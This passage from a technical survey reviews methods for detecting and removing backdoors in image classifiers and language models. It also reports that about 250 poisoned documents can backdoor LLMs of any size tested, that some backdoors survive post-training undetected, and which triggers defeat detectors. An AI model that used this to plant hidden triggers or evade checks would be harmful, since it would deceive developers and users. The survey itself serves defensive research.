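Harvey, ABCS and the decoy branch all rely on the backdoor being easier to learn than the ordinary task. Source-specific and label-specific attacks had already cast doubt on this, and Hou and colleagues found further evidence against it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet and recorded the first ten epochs. Attack success quickly approached 100% with one target class, but it stayed below clean accuracy with all-to-all versions. It was sometimes close to zero with untargeted versions, which give poisoned images random labels.

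The last hidden layer was also unreliable for detecting these attacks. For all-to-all BadNets, poisoned and clean images separated in the early and middle layers but not in the deeper ones. For all-to-all WaNet, they did not separate clearly in most layers. Hou and colleagues' method, FLARE, therefore collects information from all hidden layers. It trains the network normally and changes only the analysis afterwards.

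Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, grids that show how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position in the image. FLARE looks for the most unusual activation in every map. Many networks already store the mean μ and variance σ² of each map for batch normalisation, a step that keeps activations on a similar scale during training. FLARE uses them to calculate how likely an activation a would be under a normal distribution:

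f(a) = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Very high and very low activations both produce small values. The published formula omits the square in (a − μ)². This must be a misprint, because without the square only high activations would produce small values. Results can also exceed 1 when σ is below about 0.4, although Hou and colleagues say the values lie between 0 and 1.

FLARE keeps the smallest value from each feature map and joins these values into one long vector per image. It then compresses the vectors with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which is related to the DBSCAN algorithm used in Telltale.

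HDBSCAN starts with loose groups and gradually reduces the distance allowed between neighbours. The density λ is one divided by that distance. FLARE defines a cluster's stability as the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it first appears. A cluster that appears at a distance of 2 (density 0.5) and breaks up at a distance of 0.5 (density 2) has a stability of 1.5. If it breaks up at a distance of 1.25 (density 0.8) instead, its stability is only 0.3. FLARE splits the data into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned, because images with the same trigger should stay close together.

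Clean classes can interfere with this because images of cats and trucks, for example, form separate clusters in the deepest layers, and one of these might be more stable than the poisoned cluster. FLARE therefore removes the deepest layers one at a time until the larger cluster reaches a minimum stability. In one test, it flagged 20.2% of clean images without this step and 0.0% with it.

The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Each range covers seven or eight attacks.

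| Type of attack | Activation clustering | CT | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target class | 0–99.9% | 0–100% | 98.1–100% |
| All-to-all | 0–0.04% | 0.4–15.5% | 95.8–100% |
| Untargeted | 0–0.7% | 0.1–10.5% | 80.5–100% |

FLARE flagged at most 0.3% of clean images in these tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, it found at least 93.7% of the poisoned images in each of the ten attacks. After retraining on the cleaned CIFAR-10 data, all-to-all attacks succeeded between 0.8% and 7.3% of the time. Blend succeeded most often, but its overlay caused the same error 8.1% of the time on a network trained on clean data, so little of the backdoor probably remained.

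The lowest detection rate, 80.5%, was for untargeted WaNet and left almost 1,000 poisoned images in the dataset. Attack success after retraining was still only 1.8%. Random labels give a network no consistent rule to learn, so such an attack probably needs far more images than TaCT, which survived with about 55.

FLARE depends on batch normalisation, which most transformers don't use, so it would need another way to measure unusual activations in them. It also worked well with a minimum stability between 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.04 it flagged 33.9% of the clean images in a test with the label-consistent attack. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned and clean representations may be harder to separate at low poisoning rates.

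### Clean data, computing time and false alarms

The table compares what the six methods need and what they do to an unpoisoned dataset. The figures for ASSET come from Gao and colleagues, those for CT and FLARE from Hou and colleagues, and those for Harvey and ABCS from Zhao and Wressnegger. Changes in accuracy are relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Needs trusted images | Networks trained | Clean CIFAR-10 | Clean Tiny-ImageNet |
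|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Yes | At least two | Flags 7.9% | Flags 18.7% |
| ASSET | Yes | At least two | Flags 37.0% | Not reported |
| Harvey | No | Three | Accuracy −0.8 points | Accuracy −1.4 points |
| ABCS | No | Two | Accuracy +0.1 points | Accuracy −1.0 points |
| Decoy branch | No | One | Accuracy −0.8 points | Not reported |
| FLARE | No | Two | Flags 0.01% | Flags 2.9% |

The number of networks a method trains does not reliably predict its computing time. ABCS trains two networks but takes about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, because its final network is trained on only about half of the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the coreset is larger, it takes 25% longer than ordinary training. The decoy branch adds about 27% to training time on CIFAR-10, and Harvey takes about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on both datasets.

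Discarding clean images doesn't always reduce accuracy much. ABCS discards nearly half of CIFAR-10 and still matches the accuracy of ordinary training. But an owner can't use the discarded samples to determine whether anyone tampered with the data, because most of them are clean even after an attack. The decoy branch doesn't identify suspicious samples. An owner who wants to trace the poison to a supplier needs a method such as FLARE, though even FLARE would flag about 2,900 images in a clean copy of Tiny-ImageNet.

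## Detecting and removing a backdoor with only the trained model

PiDAn, ABL and the other methods that examine training samples can't help an owner who has only the trained network and perhaps a few clean images.

A backdoored network has learned to let one small pattern override everything else in an image, so an unusually small change should be enough to push inputs into the target class. The owner knows neither the trigger nor the target class, but can test every class and look for one that takes a much smaller change to reach than the others.

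### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, measure this ease in pixels. For each class t, they search for a pattern and a mask m to apply to clean images. These work like the trigger and mask in NONE's formula, but the mask can also take values between 0 and 1, which blend the pattern with the image. The search minimises

(average loss on the altered images when their label is t) + λ · |m|

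where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

A pattern that makes the model classify every traffic sign as one particular sign normally has to cover much of the image. If that sign is the target class of a backdoor, the attacker's trigger already has this effect, so the search should find a pattern no larger than the trigger.

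Neural Cleanse then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose the patterns for ten classes cover 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 82.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying 12.5 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 18.5. The first pattern is 67.5 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 67.5/18.5, or 3.6. Neural Cleanse flags small patterns with an index above 2, so it flags this one but not the 60-pixel pattern, whose index is 1.2.

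Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square as the trigger and poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two came from the Trojan attack, which uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. However, in a network that recognises 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 uninfected classes.

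The reconstructed patterns for the white squares were in the right place and somewhat smaller than the originals, while those for the Trojan networks were in different places and only a sixth to an eleventh of the original size. A reconstructed pattern can therefore activate a backdoor without revealing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

The method has trouble with large triggers. On GTSRB, it stopped working when the square trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes each had their own trigger, because small patterns were no longer unusual. To find a source-specific backdoor, the owner has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for GTSRB means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

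### Comparing the largest margins

MM-BD, a 2024 method, makes no assumption about the form of the trigger. For each class, it searches for an input with the largest possible margin, which is that class's logit (its raw score before conversion to probabilities) minus the highest logit of any other class. The input doesn't have to look like a real image, so MM-BD needs no clean images. Networks tend to overfit to triggers, so the backdoor's target class should reach an unusually large margin.

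*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (December 2025) identifies two weaknesses in such tests. When little of the training data is poisoned, the trigger may add too little to the target class's margin for the test to detect. Some ordinary classes also have such distinctive features that they reach large margins without a backdoor. The paper's method, class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), addresses both problems by suppressing each class's own features during the search.

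The paper explains the idea with a linear classifier, whose logit for a class is the inner product of the input with that class's weight vector. Suppose an ordinary class has the weights (3, 0, 0) and the target class has (0, 2, 1.5). The first two weights in each vector are for the two classes' ordinary features, and the third is for the trigger. The highest possible logit for an input of length 1 equals the length of the weight vector, which is 3 for the ordinary class and 2.5 for the target class, so comparing these values would flag the wrong class. If the inputs for each class must be at right angles to that class's ordinary features, the highest logit is 0 for the ordinary class and 1.5 for the target class.

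In a real network, the owner first has to find out which features belong to each class. Using ten clean images per class, CSO learns a mask over the last convolutional layer such that the network can classify the images from the masked-in features but not from the remaining ones. It then repeats MM-BD's search with a penalty:

maximise margin − λ · (average similarity to the class's own features)

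Similarity is measured by cosine, with negative values set to zero. PiDAn removes the strongest directions of a class and scores training samples by what remains, whereas CSO removes a class's own features and scores the whole class by what remains.

The table shows how often each method gave the right answer on CIFAR-10. For a backdoored network, the right answer includes the correct target class. The attackers used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%.

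| Attack | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | MM-BD | MM-BD + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean networks) | 0% | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| Single pixel | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 5% | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Input-aware (trigger differs in each image) | 5% | 44% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 0% | 4% | 30% | 76% |
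| Bpp (reduced colour depth) | 1% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only ten networks, tested five times each, so small differences mean little. The larger gains are convincing, especially for the label-consistent attack. The BadNets result is also encouraging because 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is only 50 images, though several of the other rates described as low amount to 2,500 images.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD alone does much better. Adding CSO changed its accuracy from 98% to 96% for WaNet, from 88% to 96% for the input-aware attack, from 78% to 100% for the label-consistent attack and from 66% to 88% for Bpp. CSO is therefore most useful when the trigger's signal is weak.

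Source-specific backdoors remain difficult. With one source class, CSO raised MM-BD's result from 66% to 96% for BadNets, but only from 0% to 20% for WaNet. The paper also tested an attack that adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger, much like the cover samples in TaCT. MM-BD with CSO identified 70% of these BadNets backdoors when there were equal numbers of mislabelled and correctly labelled images, and 46% when there were three times as many correctly labelled ones.

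The paper then tests CSO against triggers designed to defeat it by resembling the target class. The attacker blended random crops of a dog's face into other images and labelled those images as dogs. MM-BD with CSO still gave the right answer at least 90% of the time. An attack that trains the network to hide the difference between triggered and clean representations was more effective. MM-BD alone detected none of those backdoors, and adding CSO raised the detection rate only to 40%.

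The false-alarm rate also depends on the dataset. MM-BD with CSO wrongly flagged clean networks in 4% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 14% on GTSRB. On 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged clean networks in 90% of trials, so its perfect detection of BadNets there is almost no evidence that it can tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

### Why fine-tuning on clean images can fail

An owner who suspects a backdoor may want to repair the network instead of discarding it. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the network on clean images. These never contain the trigger, so the network may gradually lose its learned response to the trigger.

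In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that this depends heavily on the poisoning rate. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. When attackers had poisoned at least 10% of the data, or 5% for the label-consistent attack, retraining only the final layer reduced attack success to below 5%. At lower rates, it barely reduced attack success. The table shows attack success after four kinds of fine-tuning. In the last two, the owner first replaces the final layer's weights with random ones.

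| Attack | No defence | Final layer only | Whole network | Whole network, new final layer | New final layer frozen, rest tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| Blend, 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% |
| Blend, 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% |
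| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 22.2% |

Min, Qin and colleagues plotted the representations from the Blend attack to see why. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate group. At 1%, they were mixed with clean images of the target class. Retraining the final layer doesn't change the representations, so a new layer that correctly classifies clean members of the target class will also assign the triggered images among them to that class. The overlap that keeps clustering methods from finding poisoned samples therefore also lets the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

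The last column shows that changing the representations helps, but a random final layer is a poor starting point. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. Feature shift tuning, the method that Min, Qin and colleagues developed from these tests, trains the whole network with a new final layer w and minimises

(average loss on clean images) + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where w₀ is the original final layer. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is smallest when the two layers point in opposite directions, so training moves w away from the old weights. The rest of the network then has to change its representations to keep classifying clean images correctly. Fixing the length of w matters because otherwise training could keep lowering the second term simply by making w longer. The method takes ten epochs.

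*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* later tested feature shift tuning at a poisoning rate of 10%. The tuning reduced WaNet's success rate to 2.2% on CIFAR-10, but BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time. A high poisoning rate evidently doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work. When Wang, Yao and colleagues used poisoning rates of 10% to 20%, all four white-square backdoors still had success rates above 93% after one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images. The length of training, the learning rate and the choice of trigger probably all matter.

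In Neural Attention Distillation, which ABL outperformed in Li and colleagues' tests, the owner fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and uses it as a teacher. The original network then trains on the same images while matching the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. The method may be less suitable when little of the training data is poisoned, since plain fine-tuning could leave the teacher with a working backdoor.

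### Training against a reconstructed trigger

Fine-tuning works much better if some of the clean images include something that activates the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues added the pattern that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed to 20% of the clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one epoch. This reduced attack success to between 0.1% and 6.7% in the four networks where fine-tuning on clean images alone had left it above 93%. They call this unlearning, but it teaches the network the right answer when the trigger is present, rather than raising the loss on some samples as ABL does.

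Another possible repair is to prune the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed pattern. On GTSRB, the top 1% of neurons in one layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but removing it required pruning about 30% of them, because other neurons could also activate the backdoor. This reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. In one of the Trojan networks, pruning reduced the success rate of the reconstructed pattern to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An owner who tested only the reconstructed pattern would wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly worked.

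Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for small changes to clean images that make both the original network and the copy under repair misclassify the images in the same way, because the trigger's effect is likely to be among them. It then trains the copy to resist these changes, so it doesn't need to reconstruct one particular trigger.

*Robust Backdoor Removal* (November 2025) reconstructs the trigger's effect on the last hidden layer rather than the trigger's appearance. It tries to recover the trigger-activated change, which is the difference between a neuron's activation on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. The model's owner can't measure this change without the trigger. But the change must be large enough to make the model classify images as the target class, and the paper assumes that it is not much larger than necessary.

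For each class k, the method therefore looks for the shortest vector s that sends every clean image to class k when added to its representation:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(rᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here rᵢ is the representation of image i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. For each j, only the image that is hardest to move matters. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine, and standard software can solve the problem exactly.

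With only two classes, the solution can be calculated by hand. Suppose wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the hardest image scores 10 lower for class k than for class j. The shortest vector that closes this gap points in the direction of (3, 4) and has length 10/5, or 2, so s = (1.2, 1.6). Adding s raises class k's score relative to class j's by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10.

The class with an unusually short vector is the suspected target, much as in Neural Cleanse. To score each class, the method takes the length of its vector, subtracts the average length over all classes, and divides by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 for six attacks, while no other class scored below −0.55. The cut-off was −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but −3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where one class in a clean network scored −2.45. An owner with an unfamiliar dataset would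 need clean networks to set a sensible cut-off.

To repair the network, the owner fine-tunes it to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target class's vector s added to their representations. The table shows averages over six attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, where the owner had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. FT-SAM fine-tunes it towards weights where small changes don't raise the loss much.

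| Repair | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6% | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.8% |
| Feature shift tuning | 39.9% | 93.4% | 35.5% | 89.7% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0% | 92.9% | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| SAU | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% |
| Reconstructed changes | 2.4% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% |

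SAU removes backdoors more thoroughly, while the new method keeps more accuracy. Its weakest result was on CIFAR-10, where BadNets still succeeded 10.9% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced average attack success to 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9%.

Removing the backdoor does not depend heavily on identifying the target class. With a randomly chosen class's vector at each training step, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.7%. The main drawback was lower accuracy, which fell to 53.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Using the reconstructed changes to prune neurons worked much worse and left average attack success at 46.0% on CIFAR-10, so knowing which neurons the trigger affects is evidently not enough if the owner simply deletes them.

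### Following an input through the layers

An owner can also leave the network as it is and check each input when it arrives. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the input with a few clean images at every layer. A stop sign with the trigger should be close to other stop signs in the early layers and to speed-limit signs in the later ones, whereas a genuine speed-limit sign should stay close to its own class throughout.

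The method builds on an earlier one, TED. At each layer, TED sorts the clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. Suppose the network predicts a speed-limit sign. If the nearest clean image is a speed-limit sign, the rank is 1. If 11 images of other classes are closer, the rank is 12. An 18-layer network therefore produces a list of 18 ranks for each input.

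Ranks don't measure how far away the neighbours are. A triggered image may be far from every clean image and still have a member of the target class as its nearest neighbour, especially when there are few clean images to compare with. TED++ therefore estimates how far apart clean images of the same class normally are at each layer. If an input is further than this from the nearest clean image of its predicted class, it gets the worst possible rank, which is 50 when there are five clean images in each of ten classes.

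The last step uses principal component analysis to learn how the ranks of clean images vary from layer to layer. TED++ flags an input if these patterns can't reproduce its list of ranks closely enough.

Le and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over nine attacks.

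| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | GTSRB: TED | GTSRB: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

With five images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ scored 1.000 against TaCT and 0.931 against Adaptive-Blend. Looking at many layers seems to help when the last layer doesn't separate the groups, as FLARE's results also suggested. But another method, IBD-PSC, did better against BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Trojan. On Tiny-ImageNet, TED++ scored only 0.792 against a source-specific attack that gives each image a different trigger.

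False alarms could still far outnumber real ones, as they can when poisoned training images are rare. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs would raise about 500 false alarms for each triggered input. This would be tolerable if a person could review the flagged inputs, but not if the system had to reject them automatically.

### Keeping the layers of a language model consistent

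Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and TED++ all need a fixed list of classes. A language model that writes free text has none, and its backdoor might make it refuse requests, praise a particular subject or insert malicious code. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) look for a sign of backdoors that doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. They found that each layer of a clean model changes the representation only slightly, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes between early and middle layers.

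CROW measures this with a consistency loss. If h(l, t) is the representation of word fragment t at layer l, the loss is

L = average over layers and fragments of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l − 1, t))]

It is 0 when consecutive layers point in exactly the same direction. The owner doesn't know the trigger, so CROW uses artificial disturbances of clean text. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a clean text through the model and calculate the consistency loss.
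2. Find the small change to the text's input vectors that would raise this loss fastest, and apply it.
3. Run the altered vectors through the model and calculate the consistency loss again.
4. Update the model to reduce its ordinary language loss plus α times the loss from step 3.

Min, Pham and colleagues argue that this stops a trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the model. A disturbance that grew by 10% at each of 32 layers would end up about 21 times as large, while one that grew by 1% per layer would end up only about 1.37 times as large.

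But a layer whose output stays close to its input can still enlarge small differences. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope reaches 11. Training on disturbed inputs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the evidence that CROW works comes from its experiments.

Min, Pham and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by adding 500 poisoned instructions to a dataset of about 52,000. They then repaired each model with 100 clean examples, which took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

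| Backdoor behaviour and attack | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentiment, BadNets | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Biased sentiment, composite trigger | 63.3% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| Biased sentiment, multiple triggers | 18.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Biased sentiment, "Sleeper" | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, BadNets | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for CROW. The "Sleeper" backdoor hardly worked even before removal, so removing it shows little. In the last row, fine-tuning made the backdoor slightly stronger, and CROW left the attack success rate well above 5%, which Min, Pham and colleagues describe as the usual limit after CROW. Increasing α brought the rate below 3%, but an owner who doesn't know the attack has no triggered inputs to test with, and so can't tell that α needs to be higher.

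CROW also worked on models that write program code. In CodeLlama-13B, it reduced from 73.0% to 3.0% the success rate of a backdoor that inserts an extra command, while fine-tuning, pruning and lower numerical precision all left the rate close to 73.0%. Its effect on ordinary answers varied. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 10, Llama-2-7B with the BadNets sentiment backdoor rose from 2.72 to 3.80, but Mistral-7B fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

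## Attacks that use very few poisoned samples

Most of the defences described so far were tested on attacks that used hundreds or thousands of poisoned samples. PiDAn's main tests put 400 or 800 poisoned images into a single class, and the models that CROW repaired had been trained on 500 poisoned instructions. Attackers often need far fewer. This makes detection harder because most methods look for a signal that poisoned samples produce as a group, and a smaller group produces a weaker signal.

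### How few images are enough

In 2021, Li and colleagues measured the success of six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates. At 0.5%, or 250 images, four of the six succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Clean-label attacks needed more poisoned images. In a separate test with 500 poisoned images and no defence, the two clean-label attacks succeeded 62.1% and 54.4% of the time, while the other four each succeeded more than 97% of the time.

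Beyond a certain point, adding more poisoned samples barely raises an attack's success rate. When Gao and colleagues used BadNets against a VGG16 network, 250 poisoned images gave a success rate of 97.1% and 2,500 gave 99.8%. The minimum number of poisoned images needed depends on the attack, and WaNet did not reach a high success rate with 500.

Narcissus needs the fewest images of any attack covered so far. Gao and colleagues reproduced it with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10. The trigger worked 98.0% of the time, and clean accuracy was 93.1%.

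A high detection rate is less reassuring when an attack needs so few samples. A detector that finds 95% of 500 poisoned images misses 25. That may be too few for BadNets to work, but it is enough for Narcissus.

### A near-constant number in language models

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a percentage, which suggests that larger datasets are harder to attack. An attacker who had to control 0.1% of the training text would need 260 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) to attack a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

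Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. For every size they used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

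The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
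|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model therefore learned the backdoor from a share of poison about 20 times smaller than the smallest model did.

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the rate made little difference. They did not test more complicated behaviours, which may need more samples.

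The number changed little in fine-tuning either. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

attack success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The learning rate matters much more. The number needed rose from 20 to 90 between the highest and lowest rates tested. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as the dataset grows, with the other training settings held fixed.

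One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean text therefore gives the model no examples that contradict the attacker's rule, although it may slowly weaken what the model has learned. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of that weakening.

Later work is consistent with this finding, though it does not test it directly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2% of them, or 0.37% of the whole dataset) gave an attack success rate above 90%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. This does not conflict with a constant number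 of poisoned samples being enough for a backdoor, because the paper's scaling curves measure performance on clean text, and so describe general damage to the model rather than whether a trigger works.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Language models go through several more stages of training after pretraining, and the evidence is mixed on whether these stages remove a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned documents.

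Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. That test used five fully poisoned batches, or about 5,000 sequences, so it is weak evidence of how long a backdoor from 250 documents would last.

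Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to comply with harmful requests containing the trigger, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced attack success to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it to close to zero in Pythia.

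This last test favours the defender, because the training examples discouraged exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety training similarly discourages the harmful answers that some backdoors unlock. It would be less likely to help against a backdoor that, for example, inserts a flaw into program code, unless the developer also trained against that.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also found that later training can disable a backdoor. After poisoned fine-tuning, it applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When those pairs were clean, the models responded similarly to triggered and ordinary prompts.

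*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisons the pretraining data of models that write computer commands, then follows the models through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. In one set of tests after this later training, some poisoned models still produced the attacker's output without the trigger, in up to 0.06% of samples. Models trained on clean data never produced it in the attack tests, so some trace of the poison had evidently survived. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of ordinary prompts, so an owner who relied on such a test would have missed the poisoning.

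### When one sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor some models. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. Here, the attacker needs to know only the size of the dataset, the maximum length R of a clean sample (treated as a vector), the type of model, the range of its outputs and how the owner trains it.

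The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which assigns an input x to one of two classes according to the sign of f · x. Training chooses the vector f that minimises

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f · x)

where y is a sample's label, +1 or −1, and C sets how much errors count. A sample has no loss once y f · x reaches 1. At the minimum, f is a weighted sum of the samples multiplied by their labels. A sample that still has a loss gets the full weight C, and no sample gets more.

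Suppose that a poisoned sample of length r, with the label +1, still has a loss. It then adds Cr² to its own score. Each clean sample can subtract at most CτRr, where τ is an upper limit on the cosine between a clean sample and the poisoned one. With n clean samples, the poisoned sample's score is at least

C(r² − nτRr)

If this is more than 1, the sample has no loss after all, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier must therefore learn the poisoned sample whenever

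r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For a large dataset, the right-hand side is about nτR, so an attacker who uses only one poisoned sample must increase its length in proportion to the number of clean samples.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In that many dimensions, a random direction has a cosine below 0.1 with all 50,000 training images more than 99% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the bound requires a sample about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image. Even the simplest check of the data would find such a sample.

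An important exception is a dataset with a direction in which every clean sample has a zero component, such as a pixel that is always black. The clean samples then do not counteract the poison, τ is zero, and the bound falls to 1/√C regardless of dataset size. If the attacker knows such a direction, the poisoned linear model also gives exactly the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

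The theorem for neural networks has stricter conditions. It covers ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add in each layer), and it requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker also needs to know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned sample. Most of the experiments described earlier used residual networks, which do not meet these conditions.

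In practice, much smaller samples were enough. Peinemann and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to separate the vehicles in CIFAR-10 from the animals. A single poisoned sample, no longer than the longest clean image, gave the backdoor a 100% success rate. The trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so any triggered input would be at least three times as long as a clean one and easy for an owner to reject.

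Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detectability out of their analysis. Their result rules out a general proof that backdoors need many samples, but it doesn't show that a single inconspicuous sample can plant an inconspicuous trigger in a modern image classifier.

### PiDAn with less poison

Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn at lower poisoned sample rates on ImageNet and GTSRB. Above 10%, the anomaly index of the infected class stayed above the threshold of 3 for all three attacks. At 5%, the index fell to about 2, so PiDAn missed the class.

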